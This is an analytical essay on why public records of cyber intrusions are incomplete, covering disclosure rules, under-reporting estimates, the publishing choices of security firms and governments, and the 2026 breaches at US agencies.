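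In May 2025 five banking associations petitioned the SEC to rescind its requirement that companies report incidents within four days. They complained, among other things, that the provision for delays was too narrow and that ransomware criminals were using the disclosures to pressure victims. According to the law blog freewritings.law, trade associations also argue that companies risk class actions over incomplete early reports, and that investors would still learn of material incidents under other rules. Financial trade groups were still pressing for changes in April 2026, in SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S K* (2026). If the SEC agrees, a fall in disclosed intrusions would be weak evidence that hackers had become less active.

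### Reports that only the government sees

Congress passed a broader reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), in 2022. It will require companies in sectors the government considers critical to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they occurred. The duty doesn't apply until CISA's rule takes effect, and the agency missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing it. In July 2026, CISA was expected to finish the rule by September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

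CISA sent the final rule to the White House for review on October 1. Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that the rule was still pending on November 10 and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA at that time. The rule's text is not public, and which companies and incidents it should cover was still open to lobbying in October, according to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note by the law firm Wiley. It is therefore unclear whether a software company would have to report the theft of its code. Starks (2026) reported in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line* that separate rules in preparation would make federal contractors that handle sensitive government data report breaches within 72 hours.

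Even a strict version of CIRCIA might not add any cases to the public record. The law keeps companies' reports confidential, and CISA is to publish only anonymous, aggregated findings from them. CISA can already protect voluntary reports from disclosure. Confidential reporting could even shrink the public record, because the banking associations argue that public disclosure conflicts with it. If the SEC accepted that argument, the public would learn of fewer intrusions even though the government would know about more.

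### Where the 3 percent estimate comes from

To estimate how many incidents companies never disclose, researchers need a source besides public reports. They can use insurance records, because a company that hides an attack from the public will often still file an insurance claim. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate, made this way, that about 3 percent of incidents become public. Researchers working with Verisk, a company that supplies data to insurers, compared records of more than 30,000 American cyber insurance policies and their claims with more than 100,000 publicly reported incidents.

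They first calculated how often companies with a given revenue make a claim, by dividing the number of claims by the number of years of insurance cover. They then calculated how often companies with that revenue appear in the public collection. The ratio of the two rates is the under-reporting factor:

$$u = \frac{\text{rate of insurance claims}}{\text{rate of publicly reported incidents}}$$

A factor of 100 means one incident in a hundred becomes public. Multiplying the number of public incidents at each revenue level by that level's factor and adding the results gives an estimate of the total number of incidents.

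The original analysis does arrive at 3 percent. But the factor was around 100 for the smallest companies and close to one for the largest, so the overall figure mostly describes small businesses. Suppose, for example, that the public record contains 33 incidents at small companies, with a factor of 100, and 67 at large companies, with a factor of one. The estimated total is

$$33 \times 100 + 67 \times 1 = 3{,}367$$

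and the 100 public incidents are about 3 percent of it, although every incident at a large company is public. Applying the 3 percent to a company the size of Microsoft would therefore be a mistake. The figure for small companies may also be too pessimistic, because the researchers' list of businesses contained many more very small ones than the US census does. At the other end, their test data gave factors below one for companies with revenues above $100 million. Taken literally, this would mean that more incidents became public than occurred. The researchers put it down to a statistical anomaly.

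The researchers' factor was higher for ransomware than for thefts of data by hacking, so victims seem to disclose ransomware less often. This partly offsets the fact that ransomware is easier to discover than quiet copying. The researchers think the difference in disclosure is probably because the law required notice of stolen data but had no similar requirement for ransomware. Many thefts of source code don't trigger the notification laws either, so this comparison doesn't show that companies readily disclose espionage.

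Insurance records of state espionage are also far from complete. An intrusion produces no claim if nobody discovers it or if it causes no insured loss. The company may use its own staff to remove the intruder, and many policies don't cover the lost value of a trade secret. As with capture-recapture, the comparison can't account for thefts missing from both sources, so a factor near one for large companies could mean only that insurers and the public know about the same conspicuous cases. Confidential reports to governments might be a better second source, as in a British study of mandatory reports, but they too would contain only discovered intrusions.

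### Correcting recent counts for late disclosure

Late disclosure is easier to handle, because older cases show how long disclosure usually takes. Sangari and Dallal, in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, start from a simple idea. If 20 percent of incidents become public within a certain time, and 30 incidents of that age are public so far, the eventual number should be about 30 divided by 0.2, or 150. In general, if $F(a)$ is the share of incidents that become public by age $a$,

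$$\text{corrected count} = \frac{\text{reported count}}{F(a)}$$

Estimating $F(a)$ is difficult because a recent incident can be in the data only if it was disclosed quickly. Averaging over all recorded incidents therefore makes disclosure look faster than it is. The following invented record, compiled at the end of 2023, shows how to avoid this bias.

| Year of incident | Public in the same year | One year later | Two years later | Public so far |
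|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| 2022 | 24 | 36 | Not yet known | 60 |
| 2023 | 30 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 30 |

The last column seems to show incidents becoming rarer. The correction starts with the longest delay. Only the 2021 incidents are old enough to have become public after a two-year delay, and 50 of those 100 did. If no delay is longer than two years, half of all incidents become public within one year, so the 60 known incidents from 2022 are half of an estimated total of 120.

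A one-year delay occurred in 66 of the estimated 220 incidents (100 + 120) in the first two rows, or 30 percent. That leaves 20 percent that become public in the same year, so the 30 known incidents of 2023 imply a total of 150. The corrected counts therefore rise from 100 to 120 to 150, whereas the raw counts fell steeply. Calculating the delays directly from all 190 recorded incidents would have put the same-year share at 39 percent and the 2023 total at only 77.

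Sangari and Dallal applied this method to a merged collection of American incident databases. Because the typical delay changed over time, they estimated it separately for overlapping two-year periods. The delays fell into two groups. They interpret one group, between 8 and 18 percent of the total, as incidents that organisations discover almost at once, and the other as incidents that take much longer to discover and disclose. Once corrected for these delays, the number of incidents rose after 2016, although the raw counts fell.

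The researchers also checked their method by predicting how many incidents would be public a year later. The predictions made at the end of 2017 were close for older incidents but too low for more recent ones. Those made at the end of 2018 were generally too high, except for the most recent months. The method is therefore better at showing that an apparent recent decline is false than at giving the exact number of incidents.

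The corrected count also estimates only how many incidents will eventually become public. If companies never disclose 95 percent of their intrusions, it covers only the other 5 percent. Multiplying it by the under-reporting factor would count some incidents twice, because the public collection used to calculate that factor was also missing incidents that companies had yet to disclose.

The correction is probably too small for state intrusions, because it is based on delays for incidents of all kinds, and spies tend to stay hidden longer than other intruders. Suppose 20 percent of all incidents become public within a year, but only 5 percent of state intrusions do. An analyst who counts 10 state intrusions from the past year and uses the 20 percent figure will expect an eventual total of 50, when the correct total is 200.

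## What do security firms choose to publish, and why?

When victims say little about an intrusion, much of what the public learns about it comes from security firms. A firm usually needs the victim as a customer to get the evidence, and its products must be able to detect what the intruder did. The firm then decides which findings to publish. Commercial interests affect every stage, though firms also have reasons for silence unrelated to sales.

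### From customers to published reports

Security firms work mainly for organisations that can afford them, so they learn more about attacks on governments, banks and large companies than about attacks on charities. Their location also affects which attacks they learn about. Most firms that publish on hacking groups are in North America, according to *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020), and they sell most easily to customers in rich countries.

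A firm's products limit what it can see at those customers. Endpoint software, a common monitoring product, runs on laptops and servers. It often can't run on hypervisors, the systems that divide one physical server into several virtual ones, and Mandiant warns that intruders exploit this gap. A firm that mainly sells endpoint software will record few such intrusions, however common they are. It also has little commercial reason to build sensors for equipment that few customers own.

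Most findings never appear in a free report. Firms sell detailed private reports to subscribers and charge more for protection services, and they use the free reports to advertise both. Because buyers can't easily measure how well a security product works, a firm shows its skill by publishing a detailed analysis of a dramatic attack. Lenny Zeltser, the security chief at the software company Axonius, told Cybersecurity Dive that firms aim their reports at the type of customer they want. Maschmeyer and his colleagues used public statements, earlier research and an interview with a researcher at a prominent firm to identify three things that make a finding attractive to publish: an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker.

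Security firms also stay silent for reasons other than marketing, most obviously client confidentiality. CrowdStrike, an American firm best known for endpoint software, named no victims in a June 2026 report on attacks against technology companies, according to Claims Journal's *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026). A report that pools many cases can include a client's case without naming the client. A detailed account of a single intrusion is harder to anonymise, so the firm may have to leave it unpublished.

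A firm may also withhold details because it is still watching the intruders, or because they could change their methods if they read how it spotted them. Attackers react quickly, and *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that they often abandon the servers and addresses listed in a report before it comes out. A firm that has found a stealthy group through a single detection method therefore has an impressive story to market but also a strong reason to keep it secret. As a result, the most advanced techniques may be either over-represented in public reports or missing from them.

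Firms are also wary of accusing governments, which may retaliate. Firms attributed the operation to a particular state with reasonable confidence in only about half of the reports that Maschmeyer and his colleagues collected.

### What 700 public reports left out

The collection had 700 reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. The researchers gathered them from publishers' websites and community archives, and included any public report on a targeted digital threat. They coded each report for whether, and how prominently, it discussed attacks on civil society (such as activists, journalists and charities), where the victims were, which state it named as responsible, and whether it traced the use of commercial spyware.

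Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13 percent) discussed a threat to civil society. The threat was the main subject of 22 of these and a secondary subject of 30, and the other 30 mentioned it only in passing. Only eight reports traced the use of commercial spyware against particular targets, and two of those mentioned civil society. Over roughly the same period, Citizen Lab, the University of Toronto research group that Deibert directs, found that the number of countries with spyware infrastructure had grown from 12 in 2012 to 51 in 2018.

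Security firms and independent centres also differed in which states they blamed. When security firms attributed an attack on civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres named one of those three in only 6 of 17 cases, and otherwise named countries such as Ethiopia, Mexico and Saudi Arabia. The firms reported three operations against civil society in Egypt, but none elsewhere in Africa or in South America. The independent centres reported twelve in Africa and six in Latin America.

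The researchers also compared the commercial reports with records from Access Now, a digital rights group that runs a helpline for people under attack. Its requests for help from January 2016 to May 2018 were spread much more widely and evenly across the world than the victims in the commercial reports. People who call a helpline aren't a random sample of victims either, and the researchers acknowledge that the two sources are hard to compare. They also acknowledge that independent centres are biased towards civil society, which they exist to study.

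The 13 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows what share of all attacks targets civil society. If the true share were 13 percent, the reports would be representative. A case study of APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence, provides a rough benchmark. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21 percent of the targets in one of the group's phishing campaigns, and the security firm SecureWorks found 36 percent in another. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 (26 percent) mentioned civil society, and only two gave it priority.

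The 26 percent figure is a share of reports, while the 21 and 36 percent figures are shares of targets, so they are not directly comparable. A typical report covers a campaign with many targets. If a fifth of the group's targets belong to civil society, about nine in ten reports that each describe ten randomly chosen targets should include at least one civil society target. The reports clearly fall short of that.

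In the campaign that Citizen Lab studied, hackers stole the journalist David Satter's emails and leaked them with false material added. Apart from one passing reference to altered documents, no commercial report described this method, even though it was novel and the attackers were famous.

The second case study concerned a phishing campaign against Tibetan activists, which Citizen Lab estimated had cost about $1,000. No security firm reported on the campaign, before or after Citizen Lab did. Six months later, a firm wrote about the same hackers, whose methods had by then become more sophisticated.

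These two cases don't show at what stage the attacks were lost from the public record. Activists are rarely customers, so the firms may not have seen the attacks. In the third case, five commercial reports described a group called Tropic Trooper, which had attacked Tibetan activists as well as governments and companies. None of the reports mentioned the activists, but one cited Citizen Lab's research on the group, and another listed a web address containing "tibetnews" in its technical appendix. So in this case at least two firms had evidence of the attacks on Tibetans and left them out.

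Maschmeyer and his colleagues don't regard this as conclusive. All three cases also came from Citizen Lab reports, so all three were attacks on civil society that an independent group had already found. A better test would start from the firms' unpublished findings, but outsiders can't carry it out.

### How much of this applies to technology companies?

Large technology companies can pay for security, have famous names and are often in North America, so the same incentives should lead security firms to report on them more than on poorer targets. Operation Aurora, the 2009 campaign that Google disclosed, hit both kinds of target. Maschmeyer (2018) points out in *Eliminating a Blind Spot* that the campaign became infamous for the theft of Google's source code, while few people know that the Tibetan community was its other main target.

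Suarez-Roman and colleagues used a language model to extract the victims, attackers and other details from more than 12,000 reports published over two decades. Of the 9,359 that described particular attacks or attackers, 15.2 percent concerned information technology, telecommunications and security companies, second only to government at 21.8 percent. This is consistent with technology companies being over-represented but doesn't prove it, because their true share of attacks is unknown.

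Even if technology companies are over-represented as a group, some intrusions into them will be under-represented. A start-up with valuable research but no security budget, like a charity, can't pay a security firm to investigate. An intrusion that relies on a stolen password is less interesting to write about than one that uses a secret software flaw. A large company that removes an intruder with its own staff may never appear in an outside firm's figures.

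### What news media pick from the reports

Journalists then choose which of the security firms' reports to cover. In 2014 Kaspersky reported on The Mask, a group that had been spying on governments and energy companies since at least 2007. Kaspersky called the campaign the most advanced of its kind, but it received little coverage. When the firm reported in 2018 on Olympic Destroyer, an attack that disrupted that year's Winter Olympics, more than 2,000 news stories followed.

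Makridis, Maschmeyer and Smeets used regression to see which characteristics of operations reported by security firms went with more news stories (*If it bleeps it leads?*, *Journal of Peace Research*, 2024). In a summary of the study, *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage in media*, they call the combined effect of firms' and journalists' choices a "double bias".

The study's results were mixed. Operations that used zero-day flaws received significantly more coverage, as the researchers had expected. Disruptive attacks received more coverage than espionage, but the difference was not statistically significant. Attacks on military and financial targets received less coverage, contrary to expectation. It made no significant difference whether the suspected attacker was Russia, China, Iran or North Korea. The record could still be unbalanced between countries, because the study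 began with operations that security firms had already chosen to report, and any preference for those four countries at that stage would already be built into the sample.

Separate evidence suggests that journalists favour visible attacks. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* covers media in nine EU countries and shows that 30 percent of the incidents they had reported since January 2023 were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Such attacks made up only 15 percent of the incidents added to EuRepoC's database in that time. Measured against that database, an attack of this kind was about 2.4 times as likely to be reported as any other incident. The real gap may well be larger, because the database is incomplete and the incidents missing from it probably include a lot of quiet theft.

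### Two recent claims about technology companies

The high-tech sector overtook finance in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, after finance had led in 2023 and 2024. The ranking counts investigations, so it depends on how many companies in each industry would call Mandiant as well as on how often attackers break into them. High tech could therefore have taken the lead without attackers switching from banks to technology companies. Suppose that 600 technology companies and 200 financial ones would call Mandiant, and that it investigates intrusions at 30 of the technology companies and 20 of the financial ones. High tech would lead the ranking, even though the share of companies with an investigated intrusion would be 5 percent in technology and 10 percent in finance.

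Comparing risks requires this denominator, the number of exposed organisations. Without it, the ranking is good evidence that Mandiant's consultants did more work for technology companies than for banks, but poor evidence about which industry faces more danger. It is also weak evidence about state intrusions, because it includes criminal attacks.

In a blog post on its June 2026 report, CrowdStrike (2026) attributes more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the technology sector to China-linked hackers, whom it calls the sector's greatest intelligence-collection threat. The figure covers April 2025 to March 2026. TechInformed gives the full breakdown as 58.5 percent for China, 22 for North Korea, 14.6 for Iran and 4.9 for Russia.

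The breakdown leaves out Famous Chollima, CrowdStrike's name for North Koreans who use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. CrowdStrike said that including this group would skew the data, because it accounted for 47 percent of all state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against the sector, meaning those carried out by a person rather than an automated program. If the breakdown and the 47 percent figure count the same kind of intrusion, including the group would reduce China's share to about 31 percent and raise North Korea's to about 59, moving North Korea ahead of China to the top of the list. The exclusion is reasonable for a claim about espionage, since CrowdStrike thinks these workers are mainly after money.

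The percentages may also be based on few intrusions. The lowest total that gives all four percentages is 41, with 24 intrusions by China, 9 by North Korea, 6 by Iran and 2 by Russia. The actual total could be a multiple of that. If it is only 41, chance alone could shift China's share by 15 points in either direction.

CrowdStrike's customer base and products could distort the ranking, but China's share is twelve times Russia's. For Russia to really be ahead, Chinese intrusions would have to be more than twelve times as likely as Russian ones to show up in CrowdStrike's data. A bias that large is unlikely, even if Russian hackers are considerably stealthier. For North Korea to be ahead of China, with the fake workers excluded, the factor would need to be only 2.7. A count of intrusions is also a crude measure of threat, since one theft of a company's most valuable code could matter more than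 twenty minor break-ins.

The four shares add up to 100 percent, which leaves nothing for any other government. Other states very probably broke into technology companies that year too, but an American firm probably sees, looks for or names mostly the hackers of America's adversaries. Kaspersky, which is Russian, has published on Western operations that few others reported, and Chinese security companies have recently begun to name foreign hacking groups as well. CrowdStrike's figures are therefore good evidence that China-linked groups often break into the technology companies it can observe, but weak evidence about the rest of the industry. They can't show that American or allied governments don't break into technology companies.

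Others tend to omit these limits when they repeat the claim. On December 5, 2026, The Jerusalem Post ran a Reuters story, *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, that gave CrowdStrike's conclusion as background without mentioning the excluded group or the firm's limited view. The story still referred to "the past year", although the data ended in March.

### What speaks for the firms' evidence

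Security firms can observe intrusions on thousands of networks that no academic or journalist can access. That Reuters story mainly covered a *New York Times* report that suspected Chinese hackers had used an AI-driven tool called Artex to break into several US agencies. CrowdStrike had described a campaign using the same tool more than a month earlier, in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Without the firms' reports, the public record would be less commercial, but it would also contain much less information.

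Rival firms also have an incentive to expose each other's mistakes. How often they can do so depends on how often they see the same hackers, and Suarez-Roman and colleagues found little overlap. Among the 30 most prolific publishers, an average pair shared about 23 percent of the hacking groups that either one covered. Among all publishers, the figure was 1.3 percent. More than half of the named groups appeared in only one report, so no rival had publicly confirmed the account. Some of this is because firms use different names for the same group. Still, cross-checking probably works well for famous groups such as APT28 and poorly for obscure ones.

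The low overlap is useful because firms with different customers and products can fill each other's gaps. For the 100 most frequently reported groups, the best single source typically contained less than 30 percent of the published information on a group, and getting close to all of it took about 14 sources.

Critics often accuse security firms of exaggeration, which is a different fault from selection. For example, CrowdStrike's press release (2026) is headlined "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build", while its blog post describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target" for China and gives no example of Chinese activity that involves the theft of an AI model. The blog post also mentions password attacks on more than 340 "primarily U.S.-based" organisations, and the press release drops the word "primarily".

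A careful reader can catch this kind of exaggeration by comparing a claim with its evidence, and rival firms can catch more. Selection is harder to detect because every report may be accurate. Maschmeyer told Cybersecurity Dive that nobody knows how much is missing, since there is no more objective data set to compare the reports with.

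## What do governments choose to reveal?

Governments know about intrusions that no security firm has seen, because their intelligence agencies can intercept hackers' communications, recruit informants and break into the hackers' own computers. Publishing a finding can expose how an agency got it, so officials keep much of what they know secret. They release only cases that they have some reason to publicize and can discuss without revealing too much about their sources and methods.

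### When a secret finding is worth publishing

A government that has identified a foreign hacking group can accuse the responsible state in public, complain to it in private, or tell only its partners. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) sets out what officials have to weigh. The main drawback of going public is lost intelligence. Hackers may react by changing their methods, as they may after a security firm's report, and an allied agency that was also watching them then loses track of them too.

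Officials therefore find it easiest to publicise cases they can prove without exposing a source. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a parked car in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into the network of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. In October the Dutch government showed the press the men's passports, photographs of their equipment and a receipt for their taxi to Moscow airport. Egloff and Smeets point out that this would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned the same facts by hacking the Russians' computers. As a result, a failed break-in is among the best-documented Russian operations. Hackers who break into a technology company remotely leave no physical evidence of this kind.

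An accusation also has to serve some purpose, such as discouraging a kind of behaviour, disrupting the hackers' work, warning potential victims or justifying an agency's budget. Ordinary espionage is hard to set rules against, because most states spy and international law barely regulates it in peacetime. Governments that say they don't engage in industrial espionage have a stronger case for rules against it. This probably affects which thefts from technology companies become public. A Western government has more to gain by denouncing hackers who steal a design for a commercial rival than by denouncing hackers who steal source code to spy on the product's users, since its own agencies may do the same.

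Diplomacy affects when governments make accusations. The US Justice Department unsealed its 2014 indictment of five Chinese officers while the two countries were preparing for a summit between their presidents, and this moved hacking up the agenda. Officials also prefer to wait until they have learned as much as they can from watching the hackers. The date of an accusation is therefore a poor guide to when the intrusion happened.

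Egloff and Smeets describe how an agency could publish the techniques it is worst at observing to push hackers toward techniques it can observe more easily. They give no example of an agency doing this. If one did, its reports would misrepresent how often hackers use each technique.

### How the route affects the selection

Technical advisories favour attacks that defenders can do something about. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said in 2020 that the agency had named Russian military intelligence as the user of a particular software flaw because administrators have more flaws to fix than they have time for, and they act faster when they know a foreign intelligence service is exploiting one. An intrusion that gives defenders nothing to act on is less likely to prompt an advisory, however serious it was.

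Prosecutors need suspects they can name and evidence they can show a court. They can also use court powers against the hackers' equipment. In August 2026 the Justice Department said that Chinese hackers had broken into several US institutions, including NASA and the Senate. According to CNA's *US says Chinese hackers broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate* (2026), the department said that a China-based firm ran two platforms used in the hacks, and that the firm's clients included China's civilian intelligence agency and military. iTnews reported, under the same headline, that the department had seized internet domains used in the campaign.

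Sanctions also require a named target, but not a trial. Imposing sanctions can conflict with prosecution, because a government that declares somebody guilty may make a fair trial harder. Officials who hope to prosecute therefore have a reason to stay quiet in the meantime.

A formal diplomatic accusation usually needs the agreement of several departments. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) reports that in Germany the foreign office leads the process, and the interior ministry, the defence ministry and the chancellery must also agree. If each of the four independently supported 90 percent of proposals, only about two-thirds would go ahead. An accusation can also hurt the victim, since some insurance policies exclude attacks by states.

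Rupp and Paulus counted 164 official attributions by four countries between May 2014 and May 2023, of which the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. They counted statements rather than operations, so one statement about a whole campaign counts once, while an accusation made through two channels at the same time counts twice. The list leaves out statements that name no country and anything officials said anonymously. Rupp and Paulus think public attributions are probably only a fragment of all the attributions governments make.

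*Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study sponsored by Microsoft, gives examples of official silence among 19 well-known attacks, which were chosen for variety and not as a representative sample. President Obama blamed North Korea in December 2014 for that year's destructive attack on Sony Pictures. But by 2017 the US government had still not formally accused China of stealing 21.5 million personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, or Russia of breaking into the State Department's unclassified systems, although both were widely suspected. The contrast fits the reluctance to denounce ordinary spying, but three cases can't establish a rule.

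Companies and research institutes often publish their accusations faster and in more detail than governments do, as *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* observes.

### Three official pictures of the same year

Ali and Hicks compared official British and American sources for 2024 and show that much of what governments reveal depends on the rules of each disclosure channel. Their work received funding from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

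Under the UK's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, providers of essential services such as water, transport and health care must report incidents that significantly affect the continuity of the service. Some digital companies have a similar duty. Regulators pass summaries to GCHQ. Because GCHQ is exempt from freedom-of-information law, Ali and Hicks sent most of their 22 requests to the regulators. They learned of 103 reports, of which 30 concerned cybersecurity.

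The 30 reports describe at most 26 separate incidents, because five Scottish health boards reported the same breach at a supplier. Eight other reports came from Northern Ireland, where officials said none was a direct cyberattack on the organisation that reported it. Public bodies gave some detail about the type of attack for 16 of the 30 reports. They gave none for the other 14, which came from water companies, railways and Northern Ireland. The water regulator cited national security. If any of the 30 was a state intrusion, it could easily be among those 14.

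Six health care incidents in England met the reporting threshold. Five were ransomware attacks and one was a power cut. An incident qualifies if, for example, it puts more than 50 patients at risk of clinical harm. Ransomware can do that, but copying medical research normally doesn't, so these reports don't show how common espionage is in English hospitals.

Ali and Hicks also estimate that ransomware caused 83 to 92 percent of the qualifying cyberattacks on health care in Great Britain (10 or 11 of 12 reports, depending on how one classifies an ambiguous Scottish case). The ransomware count includes all five reports of the supplier's breach, in which the attackers left a ransom note. Counting that breach once gives 6 or 7 of 8 incidents, or 75 to 88 percent.

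Digital companies have broader reporting thresholds. They must report a loss of confidentiality that affects more than 15,000 British users, so quiet theft of customers' data can qualify. Theft of a company's own source code probably wouldn't qualify unless it led to other serious harm. Only two of these companies' reports for 2024 concerned cyberattacks, and both attacks exploited software flaws.

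American advisories show a different pattern. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published 17 advisories in 2024, some of them written by allied agencies. Of the 14 that described real attacks, five (36 percent) concerned espionage, five ransomware and four something else. These are counts of advisories, not victims, and each advisory may cover many victims. The espionage share also understates the role of states, because two of the other nine advisories, one on ransomware and one on password attacks, concerned hackers linked to the Iranian government.

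In four of the five espionage advisories, the hackers got in mainly through a software flaw, compared with only one of the five ransomware advisories. With so few cases, this gap could be due to chance. It could also arise because agencies like to warn about flaws that administrators can fix.

The third picture comes from the NCSC, which counted 89 serious incidents, classed as "highly significant" or "significant", among the 430 it handled between September 2023 and August 2024. Ali and Hicks compare this with their 30 reports and suggest that the NIS Regulations may miss around two-thirds of such incidents. That estimate subtracts 30 from 89, which assumes that the NCSC's 89 include all 30. If they include only 15, the regulations missed the other 74, or 83 percent.

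The word "miss" is also too strong, because many of the 89 may not have fallen under the regulations. The NCSC handles incidents at government bodies and at companies that provide no essential service. It learns of some through voluntary reports and other sources, and judges seriousness by its own criteria. The two periods overlap by only eight months, and the NCSC counts incidents while the regulators count reports. Ali and Hicks acknowledge most of these differences. The comparison shows that the NIS reports are a poor substitute for a national count, but it can't show how many companies broke the law.

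The funding is a reason for some caution, because the comparison supports the wider reporting duties that the British government wants. But Ali and Hicks criticise the secrecy of intelligence agencies' data, including the NCSC's, and call for researchers to have access to it.

A bill the government introduced in November 2025 would extend the duties to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. It would also cover events "capable of having" an adverse effect, whereas the existing definition requires an actual one. Quiet intrusions would be much more likely to qualify, but the public would not necessarily learn of them, as with CIRCIA in the United States.

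### The review board that asked why

Advisories and indictments rarely explain why a victim failed to notice an intruder. The Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of senior officials and private experts, was set up to answer such questions. Its report on the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's cloud provided much of what is known about that case. The board could not compel testimony, but companies found it hard to refuse to cooperate.

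The board's questions also led Microsoft to correct the public record. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers probably obtained its signing key. Two months later it told the board that the explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't correct the published version until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Without the board, the victim's incorrect explanation might still be the standard one.

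The board investigated in depth but covered few subjects. It completed only three reports, and just one was about a state intrusion. It never reviewed the Russian campaign that spread through SolarWinds software, although the presidential order that created the board called for it to do so.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the board and of its other advisory committees. The board had recently begun investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies, and the dismissal ended that inquiry before it produced a report. In August 2025 American and allied agencies published a joint advisory that linked the activity to three Chinese companies and described the hackers' methods. The advisory was useful to defenders, but it didn't examine how particular telephone companies had failed to notice the intruders.

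### Whose hackers appear in the record?

Rupp (2024) observes in *Striking the Right Balance* that states typically attribute operations to their adversaries. The five espionage advisories that Ali and Hicks reviewed fit this pattern, with two about China, two about Russia and one about North Korea. Allied governments also hack each other, according to Egloff and Smeets, but they seldom say so. For example, the public learned from leaked Canadian documents that Canadian intelligence had tracked a French hacking operation.

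Most of what is known about American and British operations against technology companies also comes from leaks. In March 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* reported, from files that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had taken, that the NSA had broken into servers at the headquarters of Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. The agency wanted to look for links between Huawei and the Chinese military and to learn how to spy on foreign customers through Huawei's products, much as the hackers who stole F5's source code might use it against F5's customers.

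Another of Snowden's files described an operation by GCHQ and the NSA against Gemalto, a European maker of SIM cards, to steal the keys that protect mobile phone calls. After the press reported this in 2015, Gemalto said it had discovered two sophisticated intrusions in 2010 and 2011 and had been unable to identify the hackers. It now thought the two agencies were probably responsible, but disputed that they had stolen keys on a large scale.

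Snowden's files end in 2013. The lack of similar evidence about later years is therefore no sign that the operations stopped.

Russia and China have increasingly published accusations of their own. Rupp and Paulus write that in June 2023 Russia's security service accused the NSA of hacking thousands of Apple phones to spy on diplomats. On the same day, Kaspersky announced that it had found sophisticated malware on its own employees' iPhones. Kaspersky published technical details that other researchers could check, but it didn't say who was responsible. The evidence that somebody broke into a technology company's phones is therefore good, and much stronger than the evidence that it was the NSA.

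China began making public attributions in 2020 and has since accused the NSA of breaking into a military research university. In December 2024 its national computer emergency team, CNCERT, blamed American intelligence for stealing trade secrets from two Chinese technology organisations. In a later report, CNCERT argued, among other things, that the hackers kept American working hours and took American holidays off. Western investigators use the same kind of clue, but Davis and colleagues warn that capable hackers can fake it.

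Dakota Cary, then an analyst at the American security firm SentinelOne, argued in 2024 that Chinese accusations relied heavily on old leaked American documents and lacked technical evidence that outsiders could test. Western governments often give little evidence too. Rupp and Paulus found that only some official attributions mentioned any evidence, and that few stated how confident the government was. But Western accusations more often concern hackers whom several independent firms have also studied. Poor evidence is a reason to doubt a particular Chinese claim, but the Huawei files show that the United States does not leave Chinese technology companies alone.

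### The breaches at the CIA and FBI

In November 2026 several intrusions into US agencies became public without any advisory, indictment or formal accusation. CNN reported a breach of an FBI database of criminal suspects, and President Trump then appeared to confirm the breach in a telephone interview. Days later *The New York Times* reported that the CIA and at least two other agencies had discovered a breach of a system for analysing open-source material. According to The Straits Times' reprint of the article, *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), the officials who described the breach insisted on anonymity because the government had not announced it. The CIA declined to comment.

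Investigators didn't yet know who was responsible, but some early signs, including the use of the AI hacking tool Artex, pointed to China. Constantin (2026) recounts in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that by December 4 officials were more confident and told the *Times* that hackers tied to China were most likely behind several of the breaches.

Artex by itself is weak evidence of China's involvement. A Chinese engineer released it publicly in July, and copies still circulate although he has taken down the code. If investigators initially thought it equally likely that the hackers worked for China or for somebody else, and Chinese state hackers use Artex twice as often as others do, finding it would raise the probability of China's involvement from 50 to 67 percent. Officials may well have better evidence, but readers can't assess it unless it is made public.

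Details also changed as the story spread. The *Jerusalem Post* ran the Reuters version under a headline about "classified CIA, FBI systems". Reuters had referred only to sensitive networks and said it could not verify the report. The *Times* had reported in November that the breached intelligence system was unclassified.

These accounts name the victims, which official advisories often don't. But they don't give the date of first access, the initial access vector or a list of what the hackers took, so a researcher could add the cases to a list of intrusions but couldn't use them to study dwell time. The intrusions may also have been unusually noisy. Joe Lin, the chief executive of the American hacking firm Twenty, told Nextgov/FCW that attackers who use such tools trade stealth for speed.

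## How do the filters distort counts of attackers' techniques?

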